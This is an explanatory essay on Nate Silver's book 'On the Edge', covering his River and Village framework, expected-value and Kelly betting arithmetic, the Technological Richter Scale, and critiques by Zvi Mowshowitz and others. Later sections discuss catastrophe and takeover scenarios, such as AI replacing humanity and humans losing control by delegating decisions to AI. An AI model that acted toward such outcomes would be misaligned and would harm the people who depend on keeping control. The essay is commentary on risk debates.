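# Nate Silver's River and Village and the politics of AI

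## What Silver means by the River and the Village

In *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* (Penguin Press, August 2024), the American statistician and poker player Nate Silver writes about people who take calculated risks for a living, whom he calls the River. Their rival elite is the Village, his name for the left-of-centre establishment in government, the media and the universities. The last part of the book is about artificial intelligence, and Silver finds Riverians both among the people racing to build it and among those who fear it could end in catastrophe.

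### Silver and his book

Silver was born in 1978, studied economics at the University of Chicago and worked as a corporate consultant while he built a system for forecasting baseball players' performance. Between 2004 and 2007 he played poker professionally, mostly online. He describes how that ended in his book's introduction, excerpted in WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024). Late in 2006 a Republican Congress attached the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act to an unrelated homeland security bill. The act severely restricted the companies that moved players' money, though it did not ban online poker itself. Inexperienced players stayed away, and the games became much harder to beat. Silver wanted the politicians responsible out of office, started following elections closely, and in 2008 founded FiveThirtyEight, a site that forecast elections with statistical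 models. Its forecasts got 49 of the 50 states right that year and all 50 in 2012. Silver left the site in 2023. He now publishes his forecasts in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin, and advises Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events.

The book is 576 pages long and draws on interviews with nearly 200 people, according to National Review's *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (2024). The first half covers poker, casinos and sports betting. The second covers venture capital, cryptocurrency, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good) and AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023, appears in much of it. The subjects are so varied because Silver took three ideas to his editor, about gambling, game theory and AI, and ended up combining them in one book.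 A way of thinking about bets connects them, so far as anything does.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table* gives the example of a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $20 on tails.

(0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × −$20) = $40

The $40 is an average, and a person who takes the bet once will lose money half the time. But a person who takes it a hundred times comes out behind only if the coin lands heads 16 times or fewer, which practically never happens. Gamblers call a positive expected value an "edge", and they will happily make a bet they will probably lose if the edge is large enough. Venture capitalists do the same on a larger scale. Even the best firms lose money on about half of their investments, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*,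 and they depend on the one in ten that returns at least ten times the money.

Silver's most personal example is the presidential election of 2016. His model gave Donald Trump a 29 per cent chance of winning, while prediction markets gave him around 17 per cent and many pundits even less. Someone who believed the model could pay $17 for a contract that would pay $100 if Trump won. If the model was right, the contract was worth $29, so the buyer would gain $12 on average, even though the bet would lose 71 times in 100. After Trump won, as Bayesian Investor retells it, people in the Village attacked Silver for a bad forecast, and people in the River thanked him for the money they had made. Silver came to treat the reaction as a test of who belonged to his tribe. One election can't establish that 29 per cent was the right number. The two groups disagreed about whether a forecaster who calls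 something unlikely has made a mistake when it happens.

People who reason by expected value can also go badly wrong. Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would press a button with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the world, provided the other 50 per cent made it slightly more than twice as good, and that he would go on pressing it. Each press has a positive expected value, but after ten presses the chance that the world still exists is about one in a thousand. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Silver said he prefers to seek the highest expected return only among choices with a very low risk of ruin. He thought Bankman-Fried was rather bad at maximising expected value. A taste for huge gambles is therefore not enough to make someone a good Riverian, although the River has produced several people who have it.

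### Who belongs to the River

Silver describes the River as "a sprawling ecosystem of like-minded people", from poker professionals who grind out a living at low stakes to billionaire investors. Most of them are not rich or powerful, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, quotes Silver's claim that rich and powerful people are disproportionately likely to be Riverians. Silver told the journalist Walt Hickey, in *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, that he had originally called the group a pool but changed the name because its members live in scattered places, among them Silicon Valley, Las Vegas and, during the crypto boom, Miami.

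Riverians share two sets of traits, one of which, the "cognitive cluster", concerns how they think. They reason analytically. They also reason abstractly, which for Silver means drawing general rules from what they observe and building models from those rules. And they are good at decoupling, or judging a claim apart from its context, its author and its political associations. Silver sums this up as separating the art from the artist. For example, he complained to Hickey that some reviewers of his book could not see how unflattering its portrait of the investor Peter Thiel was, because he had not stopped after every sentence to call Thiel a bad person.

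Silver writes that "Riverians love decoupling and Villagers hate it", in a passage that the economist Brad DeLong quotes. Silver thinks people on the American left tend to add context, such as who is speaking and where an idea came from. This context can be useful, since a listener who cannot check a claim learns something from knowing who made it and what that person stands to gain. Decoupling works best when the claim can be tested by itself, as at a poker table.

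Silver's "personality cluster" describes the Riverian temperament as intensely competitive, critical of received opinion and independent, often to the point of being contrarian. In his example, choosing chocolate ice cream because you like it better is independent, while choosing it because someone else chose vanilla is contrarian. He thinks people often accuse Riverians of being contrarian when they are only being independent.

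He puts tolerance of risk in this cluster too, arguing that going against the consensus is rarely the safest way to run a career, even for someone who is cautious about everything else. The evidence for this is weaker than the book's title suggests. Silver acknowledges in the introduction that researchers disagree about how far risk-taking is a general trait and how far it is specific to particular parts of life. His favourite example is Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor who advised President Biden on COVID-19, and who avoided eating inside restaurants for fear of long COVID but rode a motorcycle. If many people are like that, a poker player and the founder of a technology company may share less tolerance of risk than Silver supposes, and the River's members would be linked mainly by their habits of thought.

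Some groups in the River also fit the description better than others. Wiblin lists them as poker and sports betting, quantitative finance, technology entrepreneurs and crypto, and effective altruism and rationality. Silver told Hickey that Wall Street belongs by definition but is closer to old money and gives heavily to Democrats. Venture capitalists talk about risk more than they bear it. A founder may spend ten years on one idea that probably won't work, while a venture firm pools 15 or 20 such bets a year in a fund. Silver concluded from figures the firm Andreessen Horowitz shared with him that a top venture firm has good and great years but never a bad one.

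Effective altruists belong to the River because they put numbers on things that are hard to quantify and decouple as readily as gamblers do. So do the rationalists, a community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and the website LessWrong that studies how to reason well. Silver told Wiblin that effective altruists sometimes learn less about the limits of models than others in the River, because someone who uses a model to decide how to do good has less at stake and gets less feedback than a sports bettor, who loses money if the model is bad. He also found them too trusting, especially of Bankman-Fried, who had been one of their largest donors, whereas he said poker players learn a healthy distrust.

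### The Village and the charges on each side

Silver's Village includes people in government, many journalists and some academics, and it has "distinctly left-of-center politics associated with the Democratic Party". He would perhaps exclude the more quantitative academic fields, such as economics. Elsewhere he calls it "basically the liberal establishment" and gives Harvard and the *New York Times* as examples. In his glossary, as reproduced in a Goodreads review of *On the Edge*, he admits that the idea is not entirely original and resembles older terms like "professional-managerial class". He told Hickey that the Village is averse to risk, decides by consensus and ejects members who say the wrong thing.

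Riverians object first to partisanship. They distrust political parties, particularly in a two-party system, because a party combines positions on dozens of largely unrelated questions, and people adopt them all instead of thinking each one through. They believe the Village's claims to academic, scientific and journalistic expertise have become hard to distinguish from support for the Democrats, so they see little reason to defer to its experts. They defend free speech as both a social norm and a legal right, and they think the Village enforces conformity. In a passage National Review quotes at length, Silver adds his own complaint that politicians treat each election as a unique moral contest, never as one draw from a range of possible outcomes, and find betting on politics distasteful.

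Villagers think Riverians are naive about politics. In their view, Trump and the Republican Party have features of a fascist movement, and the situation calls for unity and moral clarity. They think a person who wants to go on debating abstractions is wasting time or doing harm. They also disapprove of the River's love of competition. According to The Daily Economy, Villagers hold that the games often favour the Riverians from the start, that Riverians risk less than they pretend, and that they are blind to their own privileges. Villagers also consider Riverians reckless, and Bankman-Fried's collapse is the obvious example. Silver partly agrees with a related complaint, that successful investors go far outside the subjects they understand. He told Hickey that the criticisms each side makes of the other are mostly true.

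### The quarrel since 2016

Silver describes the break mainly as one between the Village and Silicon Valley, in a part of the book called "Why the Valley Hates the Village". "Everyone got really mad at each other about 2016", he writes. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the Valley's irritation, traces the anger to the theory that Facebook advertisements got Trump elected. He considers the theory absurd, and thinks the technology industry began to discount other things respectable people said because so many of them believed it.

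Other grievances had less to do with Trump. Silver contrasts Silicon Valley's individualism with the Village's loyalty to groups. He quotes the Democratic data analyst David Shor, who says political campaigns seldom reward merit because they have hundreds of staff but only one real test, election night, and the result depends largely on things outside the campaign's control. People therefore advance through relationships. Silicon Valley and Washington also fought over regulation, and technology leaders grew impatient with appeals to trust the experts.

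Part of the conflict was inside the companies, where executives faced pressure from employees well to their left and blamed the Village for it. Silver treats Google's 2017 firing of the engineer James Damore, over a memo about why few women work in technology, as a turning point, because people in the Valley had assumed they were free to voice unpopular and possibly wrong ideas. Some of the hostility was more personal. After Gawker, Nick Denton's media company, revealed that Thiel was gay, Thiel financed the lawsuit that bankrupted it. When Silver asked whether this obsession with a rival was hypocritical, Thiel quickly conceded that it was.

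Silver acknowledges that money matters too. He notes that rich people usually lean conservative, and that Silicon Valley's leaders disliked higher taxes, unions and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law as head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. He told Hickey that Elon Musk's turn to the right apparently began when the Biden administration left Tesla out of events on electric vehicles because its workers had no union. Yet in 2024 Silver still thought the River's most famous members were unrepresentative, and he expected a survey of the whole group to find more voters for Kamala Harris than for Trump.

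After listing a poker cheating scandal, Musk's behaviour on X and the fall of Bankman-Fried, Silver writes that "the River is winning". His case is largely economic. Finance and technology make up a growing share of the economy, and Americans lost about $60 billion at licensed casinos and online gambling sites in 2022, a record even after inflation. Polls also show that trust in large technology companies has fallen sharply, but Silver argues that Silicon Valley can tolerate this as long as talented people want to work there and customers keep buying. This is a good argument about wealth, but it is much weaker evidence that Riverians can win a vote, where public confidence matters a great deal.

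Silver openly identifies with the River. He votes mostly for Democrats and has spent years working among journalists, but he calls the people of the River "my tribe" and says he feels more at home in a casino than at a political convention. He dates this realisation to a poker tournament in Florida in April 2021, his first after the pandemic began. He described the River and the Village to Hickey as rival groups of elites, each perhaps half a per cent of the population, and he states in the glossary that the vast majority of people belong to neither. He also leaves Trump out of both, because the Village despises him and his record in the casino business helps to disqualify him from the River.

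## How the book places accelerationists and AI-safety advocates

Silver puts both accelerationists and AI-safety advocates in the River, although they disagree about how fast to build AI. Accelerationists want companies to develop it as fast as possible and see delay as the larger danger. AI-safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want companies to slow down, accept regulation or make the technology safer first.

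### Both camps in the River

The River includes the technology founders and venture capitalists who build and fund AI. It also includes rationalists and effective altruists, among whom are many of the people who fear AI most. In July 2024, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, Silver told Tyler Cowen that the rationalists and effective altruists live "further upstream" than the poker players and investors. He said effective altruists have the analytical skills but are less competitive, and he thought the fiercely competitive Bankman-Fried had outmaneuvered them.

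Silver's sources on AI come from both sides, and none of those Mowshowitz lists belongs to the Village. They are Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress; the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander; Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing started the rationalist community and who thinks superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone.

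Readers have drawn some larger conclusions from Silver's classification. The commentator Richard Hanania infers that Riverians are more likely than other people either to accomplish great things or to destroy the world. The Cato Institute's review treats AI risk as one of several subjects that directly concern the River's interests, with Silver as the public's interpreter. The idea that the two AI camps reason alike is also an inference, since people in the same subculture can think quite differently.

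In a forecasting tournament on existential risk run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people with opposed views on AI tried to persuade each other. Silver writes that the two sides "really didn't get along", but Bayesian Investor, who took part, recalls that everyone who argued about AI seemed sane and fairly competent, and he thought they disagreed only about a few very important factual claims. This is one man's memory of a contest that attracted people who like making forecasts. If his account is right, it is some evidence that people can share a method, argue in good faith for a long time and still end up far from agreement.

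The Village plays a small part in Silver's discussion of AI. According to Bayesian Investor, Silver criticises it for ignoring what he calls the scientific consensus on AI risk. This is odd, because Silver describes the Village as always telling people to trust the experts. Bayesian Investor thinks "consensus" is too strong, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue and even about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. But he adds that experts have never reacted this way to any earlier invention. A Villager might answer that many of the warnings come from people selling the product, which is the kind of context that decoupling leaves out.

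### The same rule with different numbers

Two people can both maximise expected value and still disagree completely about whether to build AI now. The following illustration is not Silver's. Suppose that success is worth G, that a catastrophe costs L, and that the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Building now is then worth:

0.9G − 0.1L

Suppose a delay would cost a tenth of G, because the benefits arrive later, but would halve the risk. Waiting is then worth:

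(0.95 × 0.9G) − 0.05L = 0.855G − 0.05L

Waiting reduces the expected gain by 0.045G and the expected loss by 0.05L, so it is the better choice if L exceeds 0.9G. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe would be at least as bad as success would be good should therefore wait. But if the same delay cuts the risk only to 9 per cent, waiting is worth 0.819G − 0.09L and is the better choice only if L exceeds 8.1G. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions.

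| Risk if built now | Risk after a delay | Share of G the delay costs | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | L is above 0.9G |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | L is above 8.1G |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10% | L is above 18.9G |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | L is above 4.7G |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | always |

An accelerationist can accept all of this arithmetic. He may think the risk is 1 per cent, or that a delay would do little for safety because researchers learn to control AI mainly by building it. A safety advocate may think that researchers need time more than anything else, so a delay could halve the risk. They could argue at length about expected value without discussing the estimate on which they differ.

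Values matter as well as forecasts. Many effective altruists count all people equally, including those who will live millions of years from now. On this view, a delay of a few years loses almost none of G, as in the table's last row, and waiting is the better choice even if the catastrophe only leaves the world without the benefits of AI. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today will see the delay as a much greater loss, since some of them would die before the new medicines arrived.

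Silver is closer to the second view. Bayesian Investor quotes a thought experiment from the book in which someone offers to save eleven strangers in exchange for humanely killing the ten people you love most. Silver expects readers to balk, and he rejects the strict impartiality that would require them to accept. So he could agree with an effective altruist about every probability in the table and still reach a different decision.

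### Bankman-Fried and the risk of ruin

In this calculation, a large enough benefit can outweigh a catastrophe. Bankman-Fried reasoned this way about everything, and Silver uses him to show what is wrong with such reasoning.

Sam Bankman-Fried told Cowen he would keep pressing a button that had even odds of destroying the world or, in Silver's account, making it 2.00001 times as good. After ten presses, the expected value is slightly higher than if he had never pressed it. But the world survives in only one case in 1,024, and the whole average comes from that case, in which the world is about 1,024 times as good as before. If each win tripled the world's value instead, the expected value after ten presses would be nearly 58 times the starting value, but the chance of survival would still be one in 1,024.

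Silver compared this with the St. Petersburg paradox, which involves a coin-tossing game whose prize doubles with every successful toss. The game has an infinite expected value, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it.

Gamblers deal with the problem by limiting their stakes. Silver mentioned to Wiblin the Kelly criterion, a betting formula, without going into it. For a bet that wins with probability *p* and pays *b* dollars of profit for each dollar staked, the formula gives the share of a bankroll to risk:

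*p* − (1 − *p*) / *b*

The Kelly formula maximises the long-run growth rate of a bettor's money. If he has a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet, he should stake 20 per cent of what he has. Staking everything each time would give him a higher expected value, but he would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving ten bets, and after a loss he would have nothing left to bet. For Bankman-Fried's button, the formula gives a stake of about five dollars in every million. The button stakes the whole world, so a Kelly bettor would not press it.

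Bankman-Fried's position is reasonable in one respect. If "twice as good" already means twice as worth having, with every reason for caution counted, it is hard to say why a fair-minded person should refuse the gamble. Wiblin had assumed Bankman-Fried was only talking as people do in philosophy seminars. He also thought the reasoning made little sense for money, because a donor who cares about a niche cause can fund most of the good projects with the first billion and struggles to spend ten billion. Silver spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times, before, during and after FTX's bankruptcy, and concluded he was relatively serious. Bankman-Fried told him that people who never risk ruin aren't taking enough risk.

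He also told Silver that anyone who never misses a flight is spending too much time in airports. Silver used to agree, and he still accepts the argument for flights because missing one is usually tolerable. He makes a similar point about Musk, who could overpay for Twitter by billions without risking going broke. A person who survives a bad bet can learn that his estimate was wrong and change it.

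If the probability of catastrophe really is 10 per cent, Silver's rule against risking ruin forbids building AI now, however large G is. An accelerationist can reply that humanity has to gamble on AI because its other options are worse, an argument that Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* includes in a long list of reasons for optimism. If refusing to build also risks ruin, for example from war or pandemics, Silver's rule can't settle the matter, and both camps have to compare probabilities again.

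Skill at thinking about risk does not guarantee good estimates. Silver quotes a remark, which he recalled as Habryka's, that in 2022 effective altruism felt like "the world's biggest trust bubble". Alexander and others asked afterwards who could have known that Bankman-Fried was a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver was unimpressed. He thought that people whose business is assessing risk should have assessed the risks to their own movement, and that Bankman-Fried had given plenty of warning signs.

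### The Technological Richter Scale

G and L depend on how powerful AI becomes. About four-fifths of the way through the book, Silver introduces the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on the world.

| Level | What the invention does | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barely takes shape as an idea | A half-formed thought in the shower |
| 2 | Works, but never spreads | A family's private method of brining a chicken |
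| 3 | Enters an official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | Finds a paying customer | Any invention that someone sells |
| 5 | Succeeds and matters within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes at 6.0, the VCR near 6.9 |
| 7 | Leads its decade and changes daily life | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | Competes to be the invention of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
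| 9 | Changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking humanity's place as the dominant species |

Silver also puts nuclear weapons at 9, because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. The scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale it copies. Each step up means ten times the impact, and inventions become about ten times rarer. A person who expects AI to reach 10 therefore expects a hundred times as much impact as a person who expects an 8, although both might say AI will be "very important".

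Nobody can measure these magnitudes, and the placements are partly a matter of taste. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this was absurd and polled his Twitter followers, who ranked the blockchain well below the technologies rated 6 that he compared it with. He lowered it to a low 6 at best. Such disagreements hardly matter for AI, where the disputed range runs from 8 to 10. Bayesian Investor says that sceptics expect at most an 8 this century, worriers expect a 10, and almost nobody expects anything between 8.5 and 9.5.

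A chart in the book shows how good or bad the outcome might be at each level AI could reach. As Mowshowitz describes it, the chart gives even odds of a very good or a very bad result at level 10. Mowshowitz is more optimistic than Silver about the lower levels. If AI stopped at 7, he would be at least 90 per cent confident of a substantially good result, and if it stopped at 8, he would put the chance of an extraordinarily good one above 70 per cent. He can hardly imagine AI stopping at 9, since a 9 would soon help someone build a 10. At 10, he thinks a bad outcome is more likely than a good one.

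Mowshowitz concludes from the scale that many disputes about risk, perhaps most, are really disputes about how capable AI will become. He says that people who claim everything will be fine are mostly arguing that AI won't reach a 10, not that humanity would survive one. He would like them to say so openly, for example by predicting an 8 and admitting that anything above 9 would be very worrying.

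Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose two people accept the chart's even odds at level 10 and ignore the dangers at lower levels. One gives AI a 10 per cent chance of reaching level 10, so his p(doom), the probability he gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is 5 per cent. The other gives it a 90 per cent chance, so his p(doom) is 45 per cent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely AI is to reach level 10.

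Mowshowitz collected more than 30 arguments that AI will never be that powerful. He dismisses most of them, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that "AI is just math", and replies that the universe is just math too. Writing before the release of GPT-5, he did take seriously the argument that progress might be near the top of an S-curve, with each improvement costing more and delivering less. Even if that were true, he thought existing models would matter about as much as the internet once people had learned to use them.

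The argument works better for sceptics than for the people building AI. The leaders of a company trying to build superintelligence expect a 10 as firmly as Yudkowsky does, so they must disagree with him about something else. They may disagree about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Mowshowitz grants that reasonable people disagree about how hard this is, but an optimist about level 10 also needs an answer to his worry about what happens after someone solves it. If everyone has a capable and obedient AI, people and companies that hand over more decisions will beat those that hand over fewer, and humans could lose control of the future even if every machine obeys them.

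Some people also accept a 10 and don't mind if humanity ends, perhaps because they think AI would have value of its own. For them L is small or even negative, and no forecast will change their minds. Mowshowitz says this view is more common than outsiders suppose and has had practical consequences. Musk helped create OpenAI partly because he feared that people who thought this way would be the first to build AI as capable as humans.

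### Silver's own view, 2024 to 2026

Silver took a middle position in the book. Bayesian Investor says he listened carefully to Yudkowsky but found him too much of a hedgehog, a thinker who explains everything with one big idea. Silver preferred to consider several uncertain models, as Cotra does. By Mowshowitz's account, he concluded that the risk to humanity's existence is obviously real if AI keeps advancing, but that simply choosing not to proceed was not a viable option for the world at that time.

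His main reason was technological stagnation, which he discussed at length. Mowshowitz thought the conclusion reasonable but found the discussion of the risk itself abrupt by comparison. In the illustration above, stopping for good, unlike a delay, gives up all of G. With a 10 per cent risk, a permanent stop beats building now only if L exceeds 9G. If the world would also get worse without AI, because growth slows or old problems go unsolved, the threshold rises further. So stagnation is a strong reason not to stop for good but a weaker reason to hurry, since a short delay gives up only a small part of the benefit.

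By the following summer Silver was slightly less impressed with the technology. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies*, recorded on 23 July 2025, he put the past year's AI progress at about the 40th percentile of what he would have expected. He also said he was less convinced than before that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, though he doubted he had ever been fully convinced. He saw a big gap between AI that could roughly do desk jobs and superintelligence, and another between doing desk jobs and doing physical labour.

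Silver stood by his prediction from a year earlier that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. Cowen thought this was much too pessimistic and now said one to two years. He pointed out that AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, as he had predicted. Silver suspected the labs of teaching to the test. He was more struck by how badly language models played poker, where the situation keeps changing and a player has to adapt to opponents within seconds. Cowen replied that teaching to the test is sensible if the test measures something important.

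Sixteen months later, Silver's tone was very different. On 24 November 2026 he published a newsletter titled "AI is moving way too fast". In the passage he posted with it, Silver (2026) called the situation "increasingly unhinged". He wrote that it seemed "insane" to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing toward "recursive superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, without a confident plan to control it, let alone align it with broader human interests.

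This doesn't contradict the book, which argued against stopping, because a person can oppose both a halt and a race. But in July 2025 Silver had doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming, and now he was alarmed at the companies trying to start one. A poker player would also recognise his complaint that the labs were risking something nobody could win back, with no good plan for what to do if things went wrong.

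## Zvi Mowshowitz's review and other criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz is close to being one of Silver's subjects. He bet on sports, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and traded at the firm Jane Street before he took up writing about AI. The 2006 law that ended Silver's poker career also made Mowshowitz's betting much harder. He counts himself a Riverian and thinks that, after Silver, he was the person most likely to have written *On the Edge*. Silver talked to him for the book but didn't quote him. Mowshowitz's review, from September 2024, has four parts: The Fundamentals, The Gamblers, The Business and The Future.

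### What Mowshowitz accepts

Mowshowitz is sure the River is real and that most of the groups Silver lists belong to it. He trusts the gambling chapters, which cover subjects he knows firsthand, and says he never caught a mistake in them.

Mowshowitz has less confidence in the book as it moves away from gambling. On finance and venture capital, he thinks Silver gets the spirit right but accepts too much of the story that insiders tell outsiders, and credits investors with more of a good gambler's virtues than they have. Silver does criticize Silicon Valley, though. According to the Washington Examiner, he worries that it relies too much on abrasive founders who got lucky, and that it is more prone to groupthink than people believe. He also suggested to Hickey that the success of the top venture firms may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the best founders come to them first. Still, Mowshowitz's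 complaint matters for AI because many of the people who build and fund it come from this part of the River, and a reader could easily assume that they weigh risks as carefully as a good poker player does.

Mowshowitz also objects to the idea that the greatest risk is generally not taking any. In the second part of his review, he recalls a player at the final table of the World Series of Poker who kept a written reminder that folding is only a small mistake. He says that in most situations taking too much risk is a lot worse than taking too little, and that he would much rather bet half the amount the Kelly formula gives than double it.

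The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz. For an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20 per cent of the bankroll, which then grows by about 2 per cent per bet in the long run. Halving the stake still gives growth of about 1.5 per cent, but doubling it shrinks the bankroll by about 0.2 per cent per bet, even though every bet has a positive expected value. Doubling the stake is an easy mistake, because a bettor using the Kelly formula will do so if he believes his chance of winning is 70 per cent instead of 60. Mowshowitz treats poker as an exception because most players are too passive, which may be why a poker player would recommend boldness.

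Mowshowitz found the Bankman-Fried chapters a letdown. Michael Lewis had already written a book about Bankman-Fried, and Mowshowitz worries that Silver makes him look more central to the River, and especially to effective altruism, than he was. But Silver had material that was hard to leave out. Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Bankman-Fried told Silver before the trial that he wasn't sure he would take a plea deal, and that a judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years. In the crypto chapters, his prominence is only a question of proportion. It does more harm to the account of AI, because a reader might take his willingness to gamble with the world as typical of effective altruists, when those who work on AI safety are mostly trying to prevent such a gamble.

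### The Wilderness and the Fort

Mowshowitz calls the River and the Village a "fake framework", meaning a set of categories that an author invents to tie chapters together and then sees everywhere. He thinks every book of this kind needs one. But he objects that the two camps don't come close to making up all of America, which he says becomes obvious whenever Silver discusses Trump.

Mowshowitz therefore adds a third group, the Village's natural enemies, which he calls the Wilderness, a name he chose after asking several language models for suggestions. He places most Trump supporters in it. They hate the Village, but they also find the River alien, because they are suspicious of markets and of people who talk in numbers and abstractions. Hardly any of them go to casinos looking for bets where the odds favor them.

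Mowshowitz also uses the Wilderness to explain how Riverians change their politics. In his telling, the River and the Village used to be natural allies. Then the Village came to see everything as a struggle between itself and the Wilderness, and it stopped tolerating neutrality. It now treats a person who breaks one of its taboos as an enemy. Some of the people it casts out do join the Wilderness and adopt a whole set of its opinions, "usually well past the point of sanity". His example is Musk.

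Mowshowitz's account explains why some famous Riverians have accepted a new bundle of positions whole, even though Riverians say they dislike parties for bundling unrelated positions. Silver's division into two camps can't explain this. But Mowshowitz puts nearly all the blame on the Village, and he writes as someone with a grievance. Silver's account of Musk, which includes the Biden administration's snub to Tesla, fits the same facts but treats Musk as less passive.

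Mowshowitz has better evidence that the break did practical damage. He cites the writer Patrick McKenzie, who says that Google, Apple and Amazon did not offer to help distribute COVID-19 vaccines because they feared a backlash. A handful of volunteers on a Discord server became the public's source of information about the vaccine. McKenzie led that volunteer project, so he was well placed to know what happened, but he was not a neutral witness.

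Another reviewer, whom Mowshowitz cites with approval, proposes "the Fort" as the right-wing counterpart of the Village, and places Senator Ted Cruz and Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito in it. Mowshowitz insists that the Fort is distinct from the Wilderness, and both reviewers also distinguish the People, who are simply trying to get on with their lives. Silver can fairly answer that he was describing two rival elites and never meant to classify the voters. That answers the objection about the Wilderness but not the one about the Fort, which is also an elite and includes people who write laws and decide cases.

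Hanania (2024) asks in the subtitle of *The Village and the River* whether the two camps are heading for a synthesis or a war. If Mowshowitz is right, part of the River could instead join the Village's other enemies while the rest stays where it was.

### Whether the camps are real groups

A more radical objection, on Brad DeLong's page about the book, is that neither camp is a real group and that the River is just whatever the Village is not. Silver's definitions invite this objection. He defines the River by how people think and the Village mostly by where they work and how they vote, so a person can belong to both, such as a government economist who votes for Democrats and thinks in probabilities.

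The problem is clearest in Silver's chapter on physical risk-takers, whose five subjects include a lieutenant general, an astronaut and an inventor. Silver concedes that they may not be quantitative, but says they are "definitely not part of the Village". Yet a general works for the government, and the inventor, Katalin Karikó, is a biochemist who spent much of her career at a university, so both could belong to the Village if membership depends on where people work. Silver seems to place them with the River because he admires how they handle risk.

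Silver lists 13 traits of successful risk-takers, including courage, preparation, adaptability and attention to detail. The Actuarial Review's critic suggests that these may be the traits of any successful person, and that plenty of Villagers have them. Silver also chose people who had succeeded. Without a comparison group of courageous, well-prepared people who failed, he can't show that the traits caused the success.

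One of Mowshowitz's readers defended the Village on related grounds, describing the typical Villager as a doctor. The reader argued that a doctor may be alarmingly bad at probabilities but makes the right decisions under pressure in an emergency room, and said they would still want a doctor to treat a complicated illness. Mowshowitz, who headed his section on the Village "The Village Idiots", hardly allows for that kind of competence.

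The objection is weaker for the part of the River that concerns AI. Rationalists, effective altruists and technology founders often live in the same region, read the same writers and use the same vocabulary, so they are a real social world even if generals and astronauts are not part of it. That world is not uniform, though. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Silver proposed splitting effective altruism into several teams because he thought it was hard for one movement to combine six or seven intellectual influences.

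### The dispute over OpenAI's history

Mowshowitz was disappointed that Silver, who interviewed Altman, was "essentially buying Altman's party line" on the history of OpenAI. The most disputed part of that history is the crisis of November 2023, which began when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Investors, founders and many employees condemned the decision, and within days Altman and OpenAI agreed in principle that he would return under a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo.

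Mowshowitz thinks the conflict between Altman and OpenAI's board was mainly a fight for control of the company, and that Altman started it. Seeing it instead as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted it faster would suit Silver's book, which puts both groups in the River. In Mowshowitz's account, Altman had been working for some time to reshape OpenAI in his own image, and the conflict had been building long before it became public. Mowshowitz also does not regard Altman as a simple accelerationist. Altman had told Congress that he took the risk to humanity's existence seriously, and OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4.

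Some later evidence supports him. A comment under his post *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the board's thinking say that senior OpenAI leaders had approached the board with concerns about Altman's behaviour and its effect on the company's culture. The anonymous sources seem to have been sympathetic to the board. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had joined in firing Altman, later testified about the crisis. In *AI #141*, Mowshowitz takes the testimony as confirmation that the crisis was mainly a personality conflict over Altman's dishonesty and management style. Sutskever was on one side of the fight, so his testimony doesn't settle who was right, but it is good evidence of what worried the people who fired Altman.

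Mowshowitz is also a partisan here. In the same post, he describes OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation as potentially the largest theft in human history. But he sometimes criticises Altman's critics too. In *OpenAI #16*, he found an 18,000-word profile of Altman mostly fair but complained that parts were framed as a gotcha, in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

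Silver did not adopt Altman's view of the risk. Altman told him that the naysayers were "people who want to be pessimistic because it makes them cool", but Silver's own verdict, quoted in Fortune China (2024), is that "to dismiss these concerns is ignorant". So the objection mostly damages Silver's portrait of Altman and OpenAI, which is still serious in a book about AI. If Mowshowitz is right, the crisis was about whether Altman's colleagues could believe him, and a reader who sees him only as a gambler with a high tolerance for risk will miss that. The public also depends on the leaders of AI companies to say honestly when something has gone wrong.

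### The case for catastrophe, cut short

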